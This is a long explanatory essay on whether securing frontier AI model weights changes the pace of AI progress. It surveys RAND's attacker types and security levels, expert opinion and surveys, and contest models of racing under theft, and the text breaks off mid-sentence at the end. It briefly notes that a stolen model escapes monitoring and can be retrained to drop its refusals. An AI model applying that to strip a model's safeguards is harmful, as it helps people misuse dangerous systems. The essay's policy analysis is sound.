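# Does Securing AI Model Weights Speed Up AI Capabilities?

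## What the question means and what weight security involves

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its job well. Anyone who has the file can run or change the model without asking the company that made it. Weight security means stopping people from stealing or tampering with the file and the machines that store and run it. People who worry about advanced AI often consider this one of the safest kinds of safety work, because protecting a model better doesn't seem to make it more capable.

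Securing a model's weights plausibly does not in itself make AI more capable. But it may affect progress indirectly, because a company that trusts its defences may train a bigger model sooner, and rivals may be left without a copy they would otherwise have had. Its effect on AI progress therefore depends on how developers, rivals and governments respond, as well as on what security engineers learn from the work.

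### Why a stolen copy is worth so much

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), gives the most detailed account of the problem. It concentrates on weights because producing them accounts for almost everything expensive about a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its day), including chips, data, algorithmic improvements and the people to combine them. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief also needs the architecture, which is the layout of the network, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

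Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in an interview (*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris 2024) that theft also strips away the developer's safeguards. Nobody monitors a model that runs on the thief's own machines, and a little further training stops it from refusing dangerous requests. Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation appears. Nevo agreed that it does in economic competition between countries, though even there a theft might give the attacker "years of advantage". But the existence of a better model hardly matters to someone who wants to do harm with one that is already dangerous.

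A stolen copy could also become less valuable. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a scenario in which training stays at roughly GPT-4 scale while developers use a hundred times more computing power each time they run the model. The thief then saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls about fourfold a year, and still has to pay the much larger running costs. Only half of this scenario has happened. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that using more computing power to run models had brought large gains, but that bigger training runs were still improving models too. A stolen copy therefore remains valuable, and increasingly so to thieves who own data centres, who are also the most able to build on it.

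### Weights and algorithmic secrets

Developers hold a second kind of asset, the techniques for training and running models that rivals have not yet worked out. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, distinguishes a weight file, which its holder can use at once, from an algorithmic insight, which gives its holder the capacity to build. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who had learned of the method before publication would have gained no model, but could have improved every later model, given enough chips, data and engineers. The stakes are high because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

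Model weights and algorithmic insights need very different protection. A model with a trillion weights fills a few terabytes, as the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, while an algorithmic secret may fit in a sentence or two. Even inside the company, almost nobody needs to read the weights directly, because staff can get the model's answers through an interface. No interface lets staff use an idea without learning it, so to protect ideas a company has to restrict who talks to whom, and research depends on those conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect security to conflict more with productivity for insights than for weights. They note that a company might reasonably guard its weights against spy agencies and its insights only against opportunists.

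The distinction between securing weights and keeping ideas secret matters for any estimate of how security affects AI progress. Some of the slowdown that people attribute to "security" comes from secrecy about ideas, which weight security does not require. A rival who cannot get the weights can still hire someone who knows how their owner made the model. The two kinds of protection overlap, because weights reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

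### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. They include exploiting outdated software, bribery, reading a machine's stray electrical signals and military takeover. Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods somewhere. Some are cheap. A USB cable that gives its owner remote control of a computer sells for $180. Strong protection against one category does nothing against the others, so RAND groups security measures into bundles, each meant to stop a particular type of attacker.

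| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Upper range of the attacker's resources | Typical measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted weights, kept on servers only |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Copy-resistant interface to the weights, approval by several people, insider-threat programme |
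| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Completely isolated network, formally verified hardware, supervised access for everyone |

The access limits at SL3 follow from a calculation that Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris. Suppose a chief executive is 98 percent sure that each of 50 employees won't leak the weights, which is already optimistic. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. The remedy is to let people use the model without letting them read the weights file.

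SL4 moves the critical protections from software into hardware. A limit on outgoing data makes theft slow because the weights are so large. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days to copy out, long enough for someone to notice. Confidential computing, a feature of some chips, protects the weights while the chip is using them. At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. Protecting those copies to the same standard was still a research problem when RAND wrote.

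RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024 and thought that developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first revision of a standard for data centres at that level. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, put companies at least several years away from SL5. RAND's interviewees largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Anyone who estimates how much SL4 would slow theft, or how much research time it would take, is therefore taking a side in that dispute.

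### What counts as a capability externality

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general ability that are a side effect of safety research. Some methods that improve a model's safety score also make it better at ordinary tasks, reasoning or planning, while others improve only the score. Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model can become more truthful by getting more facts right, which makes it more capable, or by being more honest about what it does not know, which is a clearer gain for safety. They ask researchers to check for externalities by measuring a method's effect on general benchmarks, such as image recognition accuracy.

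Weight security would trivially pass that test because it doesn't change the model, so benchmark scores stay the same. But in a questionnaire for safety researchers, Hendrycks and Mazeika also ask for a way in which the work "hastens general capabilities". This broader question is the right one for security. The capability externality of weight security is how much it speeds up or slows down AI progress, compared with what would have happened without it. The externality is positive if security work makes a capability arrive in March instead of June, and negative if it delays the capability until September. Neither sign is inherently good or bad, since more capable AI can help safety or harm it.

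The comparison is hard to make because nobody can observe what would have happened if the same company had left the same model weights unprotected. A company that tightens security and then releases a stronger model would very likely have released a stronger model anyway.

### Five routes from security to the pace of AI

Security could change the pace of AI capabilities in five ways. Some could speed progress up and others could slow it down, and some affect the leader (the developer that first reaches a given capability) differently from the followers who reach it later.

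| Route | Expected effect on the leader | Expected effect on followers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct spillover | None, or slightly faster | None, or slightly faster |
| Slower research | Slower | Slower, if they adopt the same measures |
| Higher stake in winning | Faster | Faster |
| Permission to scale | Faster | Faster, if they have made similar promises |
| Slower diffusion | Little direct effect | Slower |

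Direct spillover means knowledge or tools from security work that by themselves make models better, or cheaper to train or run. For example, an engineer who removes software around a model to give attackers less to exploit might find that the model also runs faster. Such gains are probably small, because most of RAND's measures are guards, logs, access rules and staff checks, which don't help anyone train a better model.

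The case that security slows research is more concrete. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that security against states would slow research "a lot" because staff would have to wait for approval before running experiments, could not take much data out of the secure network, and could use the newest models as assistants only under tight limits. Safety research might suffer more than capability research because so much of it consists of experimenting on the most powerful model available. This is a forecast by someone who works in the field, not a measurement. Brundage also expects security to slow research, but thinks most individual measures would slow it by far less than the 50 percent that would make them untenable for a company, and expects shared research to make them less burdensome.

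A competitor's stake in winning is the difference between the payoffs for finishing first and second. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that compete for a prize, and in its baseline this competition accounts for most of the gap between the incentives of racing labs and those of coordinated ones. Extending this result to theft is an inference. If the runner-up can steal the winner's model, it loses less by finishing second, so securing weights raises the stake in winning and gives every lab more reason to hurry. But theft also keeps rivals close behind, which can make a leader hurry, so the effect of securing weights could run the other way.

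Securing model weights can speed up scaling when a developer has promised not to scale without adequate security. Several frontier developers have published policies that require stronger security for more dangerous models, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Having the security ready sooner lets a developer pass a threshold sooner if it would really have stopped there to wait, but makes no difference if it would have gone ahead anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss a related worry, that safety work creates a false sense of safety and leads to earlier deployment.

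Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the developer that first had it to others. Nevo spoke of years of advantage for a thief, while Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. Both can be right because they have different followers in mind. Theft saves a follower at most the time it would have needed to build an equivalent model, which is months for the nearest rival but may be many years for a group without the chips or the talent. Weight security matters most for keeping the capability from such a group, although the group might instead gain some of it by training its own model on the leader's outputs (distillation).

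Security may also entrench closed developers, which keep their weights private. Large companies can better afford SL4, and SL5 may require a government's help. A developer that lets anyone download its weights has no secret weights to protect. Entrenchment would affect who leads, but a field with fewer leaders could move faster or slower.

An example with invented numbers shows how the routes combine. A company has promised not to train its next model until it reaches SL4. A grant pays for a team that gets the company there four months earlier than it would have managed alone. The team's work teaches nobody anything about training models, so the direct spillover is zero. The new approval procedures delay the researchers by one month. The next model therefore arrives three months early, so the total effect is not near zero even though the spillover is. The grant also slows down a rival that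 had planned to steal this model. The rival must now build its own, and reaches the same capability nine months later than it would have by theft.

A leading company that slows down alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead over the nearest rival. If it slows itself by six months and a less careful rival is three months behind, the frontier slips by only three months and the rival takes the lead. With gaps as short as those Brundage describes, security that one company adopts alone cannot slow the frontier by much, however much it slows that company. The frontier slows more if all the leading developers adopt the same measures at about the same time.

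## Expert judgement: why most call the spillover near zero, and who disagrees

Of the five routes, experts come closest to agreement on direct spillover. People who recommend weight security describe it as ordinary computer security applied to an unusually valuable file, and they don't expect it to make models better. They rarely estimate the spillover, and the best-known advocates give no figure. The near-zero view follows from how they describe the work, not from any attempt to measure its effects.

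### The case for near zero

*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, by Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim, made an early case for better AI security in 2022. Ladish then worked on the security team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Heim worked on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI. They expected state hackers to target any organisation close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They argued that better security would reduce the danger by easing the competitive pressure on developers and by making it harder for incautious groups to build such systems. They don't explain why the pressure would ease, but presumably a developer that doesn't fear theft can take longer over safety. Either effect would slow AI down rather than leave its pace unchanged.

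Most of their practical advice would suit any company. They recommend up-to-date devices, end-to-end encryption, strong multifactor login, staff training and background checks. The one thing they hope AI research will take from security is the "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways to make a system fail. They want it to reach AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The same habit might occasionally help someone who trains models, but the spillover would be faint.

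Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, named four priorities for dealing with AI in a 2023 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours (*Holden Karnofsky's four part playbook for dealing with AI*). They were information security, alignment research, standards and monitoring, and a successful but careful AI company. 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) includes his fuller argument for security. Karnofsky thinks security helps whichever AI risk worries you, because theft can undo a developer's other safety work. He also calls security "a relatively mature field", which people can learn elsewhere and then apply to AI.

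The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that an enormous effort might raise the cost of stealing a model to a billion dollars, which a large state would happily pay, and so might only give "false comfort". Karnofsky doubted it. He argued that a company's many good security staff would tell it if its model wasn't safe, and that thieves often bungle difficult jobs. Even a delay of some months could matter, he said, since the developer might have a better model by then. This last reply bears directly on capability externalities, because it relies on security changing the pace of AI, at least for the thief.

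Ladish returned to the subject in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. By then he ran Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the misuse of AI. He thought most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. But he called securing weights one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because, unlike alignment, it needs no new fundamental science. Experts already know a great deal about how to secure each part of a computer system.

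Together, these statements make the case that AI developers learn little about training from security work. Security staff protect networks, machines and accounts rather than train models, and their knowledge comes from defending other computer systems. People who disagree about almost everything else in AI also want this security work done.

The point about who does the work seems sound. The point about where the knowledge comes from is strongest for the lower security levels, where the measures are standard, and weaker for SL5. Ladish repeated RAND's suggestion that the research and development for SL5 could take as long as five years. Some of it would produce new hardware and software for running large models, and if security work ever makes models cheaper to run, it will probably do so through that hardware and software.

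Broad support for security is weaker evidence. The case that such support exists rests largely on an exchange in the 80,000 Hours collection between Wiblin and Tantum Collins, a guest who discussed AI policy. Wiblin suggested that strong security should please national security officials, who don't want dangerous technology to reach terrorists or rival states, as well as people who fear human extinction. He guessed that most others would consider it good or at worst neutral, and Collins agreed, but both were guessing at what others think. Even if they guessed right, a shared wish for security doesn't show that its spillover is zero, since an official may want security because it keeps a rival country's AI behind.

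The collection is a set of podcast extracts, not a poll, and several of the 15 guests discuss other matters, such as DNA screening and the hacking of neural implants. Some of the remarks about AI companies suggest that security affects the pace of AI. Nova DasSarma, a security specialist, agreed that the difficulty of securing models is one reason not to train models that would be disastrous if they leaked. If so, better security removes a reason not to scale up. Nick Joseph of Anthropic expected to trade some productivity for security. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget and would put any company that paid for it at a competitive disadvantage. These last two remarks suggest that security slows research, though none of the three speakers was discussing externalities.

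Karnofsky has since become less sure that weights should come first. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its safety policy, and gave his view of a new version of that policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He still considers weight security extremely important, but he now has a better sense of how hard it is to stop the strongest attackers. He also worries that the company's focus on weights drew effort away from duller, more general improvements. He saw no plausible way to withstand state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing AI development or doing something with a similar effect. On his view, then, reaching that level of security so soon would have a large effect on capabilities, by slowing the company down.

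Most of these advocates have ties to the industry or to one another. Ladish was on Anthropic's security team when he and Heim wrote their post. Karnofsky disclosed in 2023 that his wife was Anthropic's president, and 80,000 Hours disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its largest financial supporter. People who understand a field tend to work in it, so these ties don't discredit what the advocates say about how security work is done. But the ties do make it important to have other evidence on whether that work has unwelcome side effects.

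### Surveys and rankings

Surveys can reach people with no stake in security, so they may be a better guide than individual advocates. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Participants chose the fields they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The statement on importance was that solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score for each area.

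| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Rank by promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 1 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 23 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 31 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 44 |

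The raters thought securing weights was very important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. This is closer to Ladish's view than it seems, because he called the problem tractable given huge investment. The exact rank means very little because only four people rated weight security. If one of them had scored its tractability a single point higher, it would have risen from 31st to 22nd.

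The four were probably not outsiders either. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people whose work they had cited as examples of each area, which for weight security included RAND's report. Respondents then picked the fields that matched their own expertise. This is a sensible way to find people who understand the subject, but it again relies on specialists to judge the value of their own specialty.

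Nobody asked the respondents about capability externalities, but one raised the matter about the top-ranked area, which tries to forecast what new abilities will appear as models grow. This person worried that the research would also advance dual-use capabilities, which can serve harmful as well as useful ends, and that this could offset the safety benefit. The area still ranked first because the scoring had no way to subtract such a drawback. Weight security's rank therefore doesn't show whether its externality is large or small.

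The other relevant ranking comes from people closer to the security industry. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 14 participants, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, rated a long list of possible projects by how much each would matter for advancing AI security. In the published ranking by importance, a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI came first, confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth.

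The order depends heavily on how Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings. They counted a 5 as 100 points and a 4 as 10, then took the average. One more 5 in place of a 4 would have lifted the weight module from eighth to fifth. A 1 counted as minus 10, presumably for projects that would do harm. The published averages and spreads imply that nobody gave a 1 to either the weight module or confidential computing. This is the best evidence in either ranking on whether experts see a serious downside, but it is weak because the question was about progress in AI security, not AI progress.

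Both projects did badly on cost-effectiveness, which Gekker and colleagues calculated as

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

Confidential computing scored 0.02 and the weight module 0.03, while a public hub of security resources scored 2.29. Projects score low if they are hard or if many others are already pursuing them. If companies would build a protection anyway, one more team working on it has little effect on either security or the capabilities spillover.

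Three of the people who wrote *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. They disclosed that Irregular could profit from the recommendations, and RAND had outside reviewers check for bias. Invitations to take part also went out through professional networks. Neither fact makes the ranking wrong, but the people who produced it had already chosen to work on security or closely related problems.

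The argument from ordinary computer security supports a near-zero spillover for keeping weights safe, but not for everything that people now call AI security. For example, the workshop's fifth-ranked priority was research on getting AI to write more secure code. A model that writes better code is more capable, so this research has a direct spillover almost by definition.

A larger survey, *Prioritization of risks from artificial intelligence*, asked 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI, not the research meant to reduce them. So the surveys indicate that specialists consider weight security important, but none measures how they think it affects the pace of AI.

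### The dissent

Early readers of Ladish and Heim's post raised doubts about the indirect effects. One wondered whether the risk of theft was already limiting what companies would spend on a large model. Another doubted that security affected progress much, since little of the research that advances AI spreads between researchers through espionage.

Peter Jordan's *Hot Take* challenges what Jordan calls the "consensus view" that stronger security at leading AI companies would be good. Jordan argues that each improvement in security makes winning more valuable, which makes investment and racing more attractive. At the extreme, if anyone could steal any model, only philanthropists would pay to develop AGI, but the first company or country to develop it could dominate everyone else if theft were impossible.

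Jordan also raises a problem with the post's argument. By its reasoning, nobody should invest heavily in AGI while states can steal the models, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion explicitly to build it. Jordan admits to finding this confusing and asks readers why investors would take the risk. Either they don't expect theft to cost them much, or something else makes investing worthwhile. In both cases, better security would add less to the incentive to invest than the two extremes suggest.

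A milder objection than Jordan's is that protecting weights could plausibly encourage states to race. A critic can hold this view without thinking that the extra racing is likely or that weight security does harm on balance. The possibility alone is enough reason to deny that the work is a totally safe win.

Neither objection contradicts the view that direct spillover is near zero. Jordan doesn't suggest that security engineers learn anything that would help them train a better model. Jordan disagrees with Ladish and Heim about competitive pressure, which Ladish and Heim expect security to reduce and Jordan expects to grow as a result of security. Neither side offers data, and so few of the people who favour security have addressed the question that counting opinions settles little.

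Jordan also grants that the case for better security is "much stronger" if misuse is the main worry, and says the post ignores misuse to stay short. That is a large concession, because keeping dangerous models away from malicious people is a central reason for securing weights. But Jordan adds that where security is obviously bad, companies may see that others would misuse a dangerous capability, and so decide not to create it. DasSarma, who wants better security, gave much the same reason for holding back.

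## Theory: how protection from theft changes the incentive to race

A small model shows what would have to be true for Jordan, or for Ladish and Heim, to be right about competitive pressure. Its numbers are invented, so it can illustrate the direction of an incentive but not its real size.

### A prize that the loser can steal

Two competitors, A and B, are racing to build the same powerful model. A sole winner gets a benefit V, which could be profit or military advantage. The loser then suffers a loss D, because it faces a rival with a model it cannot match. But with probability s the loser steals the winner's model, and each of them gets V/2. The winner can therefore expect

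(1 − s)V + sV/2,

and the loser can expect

−(1 − s)D + sV/2.

The stake in winning is the difference between these two amounts. The V/2 terms cancel, which leaves

stake = (1 − s)(V + D).

If V is 100, D is 60 and theft succeeds 80 percent of the time, the winner can expect 60 and the loser 28, so the stake is 32. If both sides improve their security until theft succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the winner can expect 90 and the loser −38, so the stake rises to 128. Over two thirds of that increase comes from the loser's lower expected payoff. In this example, security increases the incentive to race mainly by making it worse to lose.

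A contest model turns the stake into effort. In the standard version, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and each unit of effort costs one unit of payoff. If A's effort is a, B's is b and the stake is S, then A gains

S × a/(a + b) − a

compared with losing without having tried. A keeps adding effort until one more unit no longer pays for itself, which happens when S × b/(a + b)² = 1. Two equal rivals end up with the same effort, S/4. The improvement in security therefore raises each side's effort from 8 to 32.

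More effort speeds up progress only if the competitors use it to finish the model sooner. They could also spend it on lobbying or poaching each other's staff, which may change who wins without speeding up development.

The result is less intuitive when only A secures its weights. B can then steal A's model 20 percent of the time, while A can still steal B's 80 percent of the time. A can expect 90 if it wins and 28 if it loses, so its stake rises from 32 to 62. B can expect 60 if it wins and −38 if it loses, so its stake rises from 32 to 98. B's stake grows more because B can now rarely steal A's model if it loses. B therefore tries harder than A, and its chance of finishing first rises from 50 to 61 percent. After subtracting the cost of its effort, A's expected payoff rises only from 36 to 37, while B's falls from 36 to about −1.

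That imbalance depends on assuming that two owners of the same model each get half the benefit. If competition between them destroyed most of the model's value, leaving each with less than 20, A's stake would rise more than B's. When both sides secure their weights equally, the amount each gets from a shared model doesn't affect the stakes, because theft leaves winner and loser with the same amount.

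| Who secures its weights | Stakes of A and B | Efforts of A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 32 and 32 | 8 and 8 |
| Only A | 62 and 98 | 15 and 23 |
| Both | 128 and 128 | 32 and 32 |
| Neither, with 200 of commercial income for the leader | 232 and 232 | 58 and 58 |
| Both, with 200 of commercial income for the leader | 328 and 328 | 82 and 82 |

If security leaves a rival in B's position further behind, the rival may respond by taking more risks. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The experiment didn't involve theft, though, and people playing a game may behave very differently from a company's board or a government.

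### Why investors fund models that others could steal

If theft always succeeds, s is 1 and the stake is zero. A stake of zero doesn't explain why investors put so much money into OpenAI, which is the puzzle Jordan raises.

The last two rows of the table suggest an answer. A leading company earns money from customers, who pay for a working service, and a spy agency with a copy of the weights doesn't usually offer them one. Suppose the leader earns 200 from customers whether or not the weights are stolen. The stake is then 232 when theft is likely and 328 when it is unlikely. Better security raises the stake by 41 percent, whereas without the customer income it would raise it fourfold. Even when theft is likely, an investor is paying mainly for the 200 that comes from customers.

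Investors may also think that theft by the rivals they care about is unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, although a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet. If s is already 0.2, perfect security raises the stake only from 128 to 160. With commercial income included, the stake rises from 328 to 360, or about 10 percent.

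Both answers fit companies better than governments. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents a country's sense of security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its opponent's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. To apply this to theft, suppose the winner has a capability of 1 and the loser has none. The winner then scores 1 and the loser −ψ, but after a theft both score 1 − ψ. The stake is therefore (1 − s)(1 + ψ). A company that mostly wants to sell subscriptions has a ψ near zero, while a government that fears domination might have a ψ of 1 or more, and it has no subscription income to weaken the effect. So the racing objection should be strongest where states compete for military advantage.

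Better security adds less to the incentive to race if leads disappear even without theft. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. If, half the time, the loser would soon match the winner by its own work, the stakes in the original example halve, to 16 without better security and 64 with it. With the commercial income included, better security raises the stake from 216 to 264, or 22 percent.

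### Larger models of the race

Economists and AI researchers have studied AI races for about a decade, usually without considering theft. The best-known early model comes from *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) groups it with models in which developers make a single decision and may sacrifice safety to finish first. The risk of theft weakens the incentive to finish first, but only because theft would give someone else a dangerous model.

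*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two players who choose between racing and a moratorium. A player who wins safely gets 1, and one who loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and corresponds closely to the stake. Racing increases both a player's chance of winning and the danger of disaster. If W is zero, the loser does as well as the winner, so racing only adds danger. W is smaller if the loser can steal the winner's model, so securing the weights would increase it.

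*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* comes closest to a full treatment of universal theft, with a result about openness. In its model, three labs compete during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs put half of their computing power into capability research and finish the period in 18 months. If every lab instead publishes its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, so none has a competitive reason to hurry. Each lab's research also moves all the labs forward together, so each lab takes full account of the danger it adds. The labs slow to the pace that a common rule would set, and the period lasts 69 months.

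Real theft is slower and less complete than that. A thief may need months to get the weights, and the weights don't reveal all the methods used to produce them. The paper notes that delayed or partial publication would bring back some of the race. A less extreme variant may therefore be more relevant. In the baseline, a lab with a one-year head start has two and a half times a rival's chance of winning the prize. If a head start counts for half as much (on the model's logarithmic scale), racing labs cut capability research from 50 to 8 percent of their computing power and take 29 months. If it counts for twice as much, they put 95 percent into capability research and take under 15 months.

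Two features of the model help to produce these large responses. Li Gan, the economist who built the model, chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend exactly half of their computing power on capability research, rather than estimating it from data. The labs also slow down only because delay gives safety research time to reduce the danger. Without that effect, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule have any reason to wait, so making theft easier would not slow them through this route.

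Models that include theft directly are rare and simple. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a table of payoffs for two competitors that can race or cooperate. It modestly lowers the benefit of racing against an opponent that holds back, because the racer may lose its lead, for example through weight theft. It also accepts that developers might use AI to improve their defences until they could reliably stop cyberattacks. That would remove one reason for lowering the benefit, so better security makes racing more attractive in this model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares open with restricted release, but leaves it to later work to separate theft from leaks and independent development.

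### Moats and timing

Trevor Levin, who posts on the forum LessWrong as tlevin, started the most detailed argument over whether protection from theft strengthens or weakens the incentive to race. He wrote that nobody should be able to steal a model capable of greatly accelerating AI research, since theft would leave several developers under enormous pressure to rush. The user habryka, one of LessWrong's developers, doubted this, replying that a developer might be much less tempted to sprint towards AGI if opponents could catch up almost immediately.

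habryka put more weight on another benefit of theft, which is that it lets rivals check on each other. Imagine two countries with equally good models, each of which sees a 30 percent chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be terrible, each invests more to be safe. The other notices and invests more in turn. A country that can steal its opponent's model at least knows where it stands, and habryka compared this to knowing how many nuclear weapons an opponent has.

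Fudenberg and Koh provide some formal support for the argument about checking. They study two firms that can slow down to let safety research catch up. Slowing down is harder to sustain when each firm can hide its newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. But checking doesn't require having the weights. Participants in the exchange suggested giving rivals limited access to a model through an interface, or relying on ordinary spying. habryka answered that it is very hard to know whether an interface connects to a rival's strongest model.

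An agreement to pause AI development may hold even if spying is not very good at detecting cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, either of which might secretly continue development. In the main example, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time is enough to deter it at the start of the pause. This figure depends on assumed payoffs and rises if cheating becomes more tempting. The result still suggests that a country could secure its weights while letting others see enough for an agreement to hold.

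tlevin also pointed out that the comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. Counting an opponent's warheads doesn't give you the warheads, and having more of them barely helps you make the next one. A stolen model can do both. habryka agreed that this was an important argument against letting models spread, and called it very scary that more of the world's resources could then go into AI research using the most advanced system.

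Another participant asked when extreme security would arrive, rather than whether to have security at all. Suppose a company, mainly for commercial reasons, builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, despite the risk of theft. China steals the model. The US government then locks down the company, so later models are safe from theft, but China already has the one that accelerates research. The United States must then race to stay ahead. If the security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a stronger position in negotiations.

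The contest model can accommodate this argument if one side starts with an advantage. Let each unit of the leader's effort count for as much as k units of the follower's. With a stake of S, each side then exerts an effort of

S × k/(1 + k)².

When k is 1, the two sides are level and the formula gives S/4, as before. When k is 4, the leader wins 80 percent of the time, so the follower has less reason to try and the leader doesn't need to try as hard.

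If neither side ever secures its weights, the two stay level with a stake of 32, and each exerts an effort of 8. If a theft makes them level and a lockdown then raises the stake to 128, each exerts 32. If the lockdown comes before any theft and the leader keeps its fourfold advantage, each exerts about 20. Early security therefore makes the race more intense than permanent insecurity would, but less intense than a theft followed by a lockdown.

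The two sides of the exchange disagree partly about what would happen without the extra security work. habryka expected that model weights would normally have no protection against state attackers, because protecting something like them from states would be an unprecedented achievement in computer security. If so, the fair comparison is with an effort of 8, and successful security speeds up the race. The other participant expected a government to impose a lockdown eventually. If that is right, the fair comparison is with an effort of 32, and having the security ready sooner slows the race.

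The participant who made the timing argument also conceded that if nobody prepares extreme security in advance, developers might have to pause while they build it, and that preparation would remove this pause. But the participant doubted the pause would happen and thought it might come too early to be most useful.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Abiri discusses, leaked weights from a fictional model called Agent-2 similarly set off a sprint between the United States and China. Fiction can't show that governments would behave this way, but the scenario makes it easy to imagine a theft that intensifies a race. The simple formula for the stake rules out this possibility because it treats the race as over once somebody has won.

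### Whether a larger lead buys caution or speed

tlevin gave a worked example of what a theft could cost. Company X has a model that can automate 90 percent of AI research. At full speed, X could build a much better model in four months and a more or less superintelligent one in another four. Company Y has a fifth of X's computing power. If Y gets the weights, it needs about 20 months for each of those steps, which seems to leave X plenty of time. But X is unsure of the figures and thinks Y could need as little as five months in all. X can't count on winning even at full speed.

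If Y can't get the weights, it must first spend another 12 to 24 months building a comparable model, so X can count on at least 12 + 5 = 17 months. That is about twice the eight months X needs, so it can devote half of its computing power to safety and use the extra time to negotiate with Y. Theft would have shortened X's safe lead by a year and left it almost no room for caution.

X doesn't have to use the year that way. tlevin worried more about a company that kept its progress secret and tried to seize enormous power. The original post therefore called for transparency as well as security, so that outsiders could press the leader to use its lead responsibly.

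Fudenberg and Koh's model shows when profit alone would make a leader cautious. Two firms choose how fast to advance, while safety advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α (alpha) as it advances at top speed, and shrinks at rate β (beta) as its rival does. Two firms that start level with safety do better by keeping pace with it forever than by racing forever if

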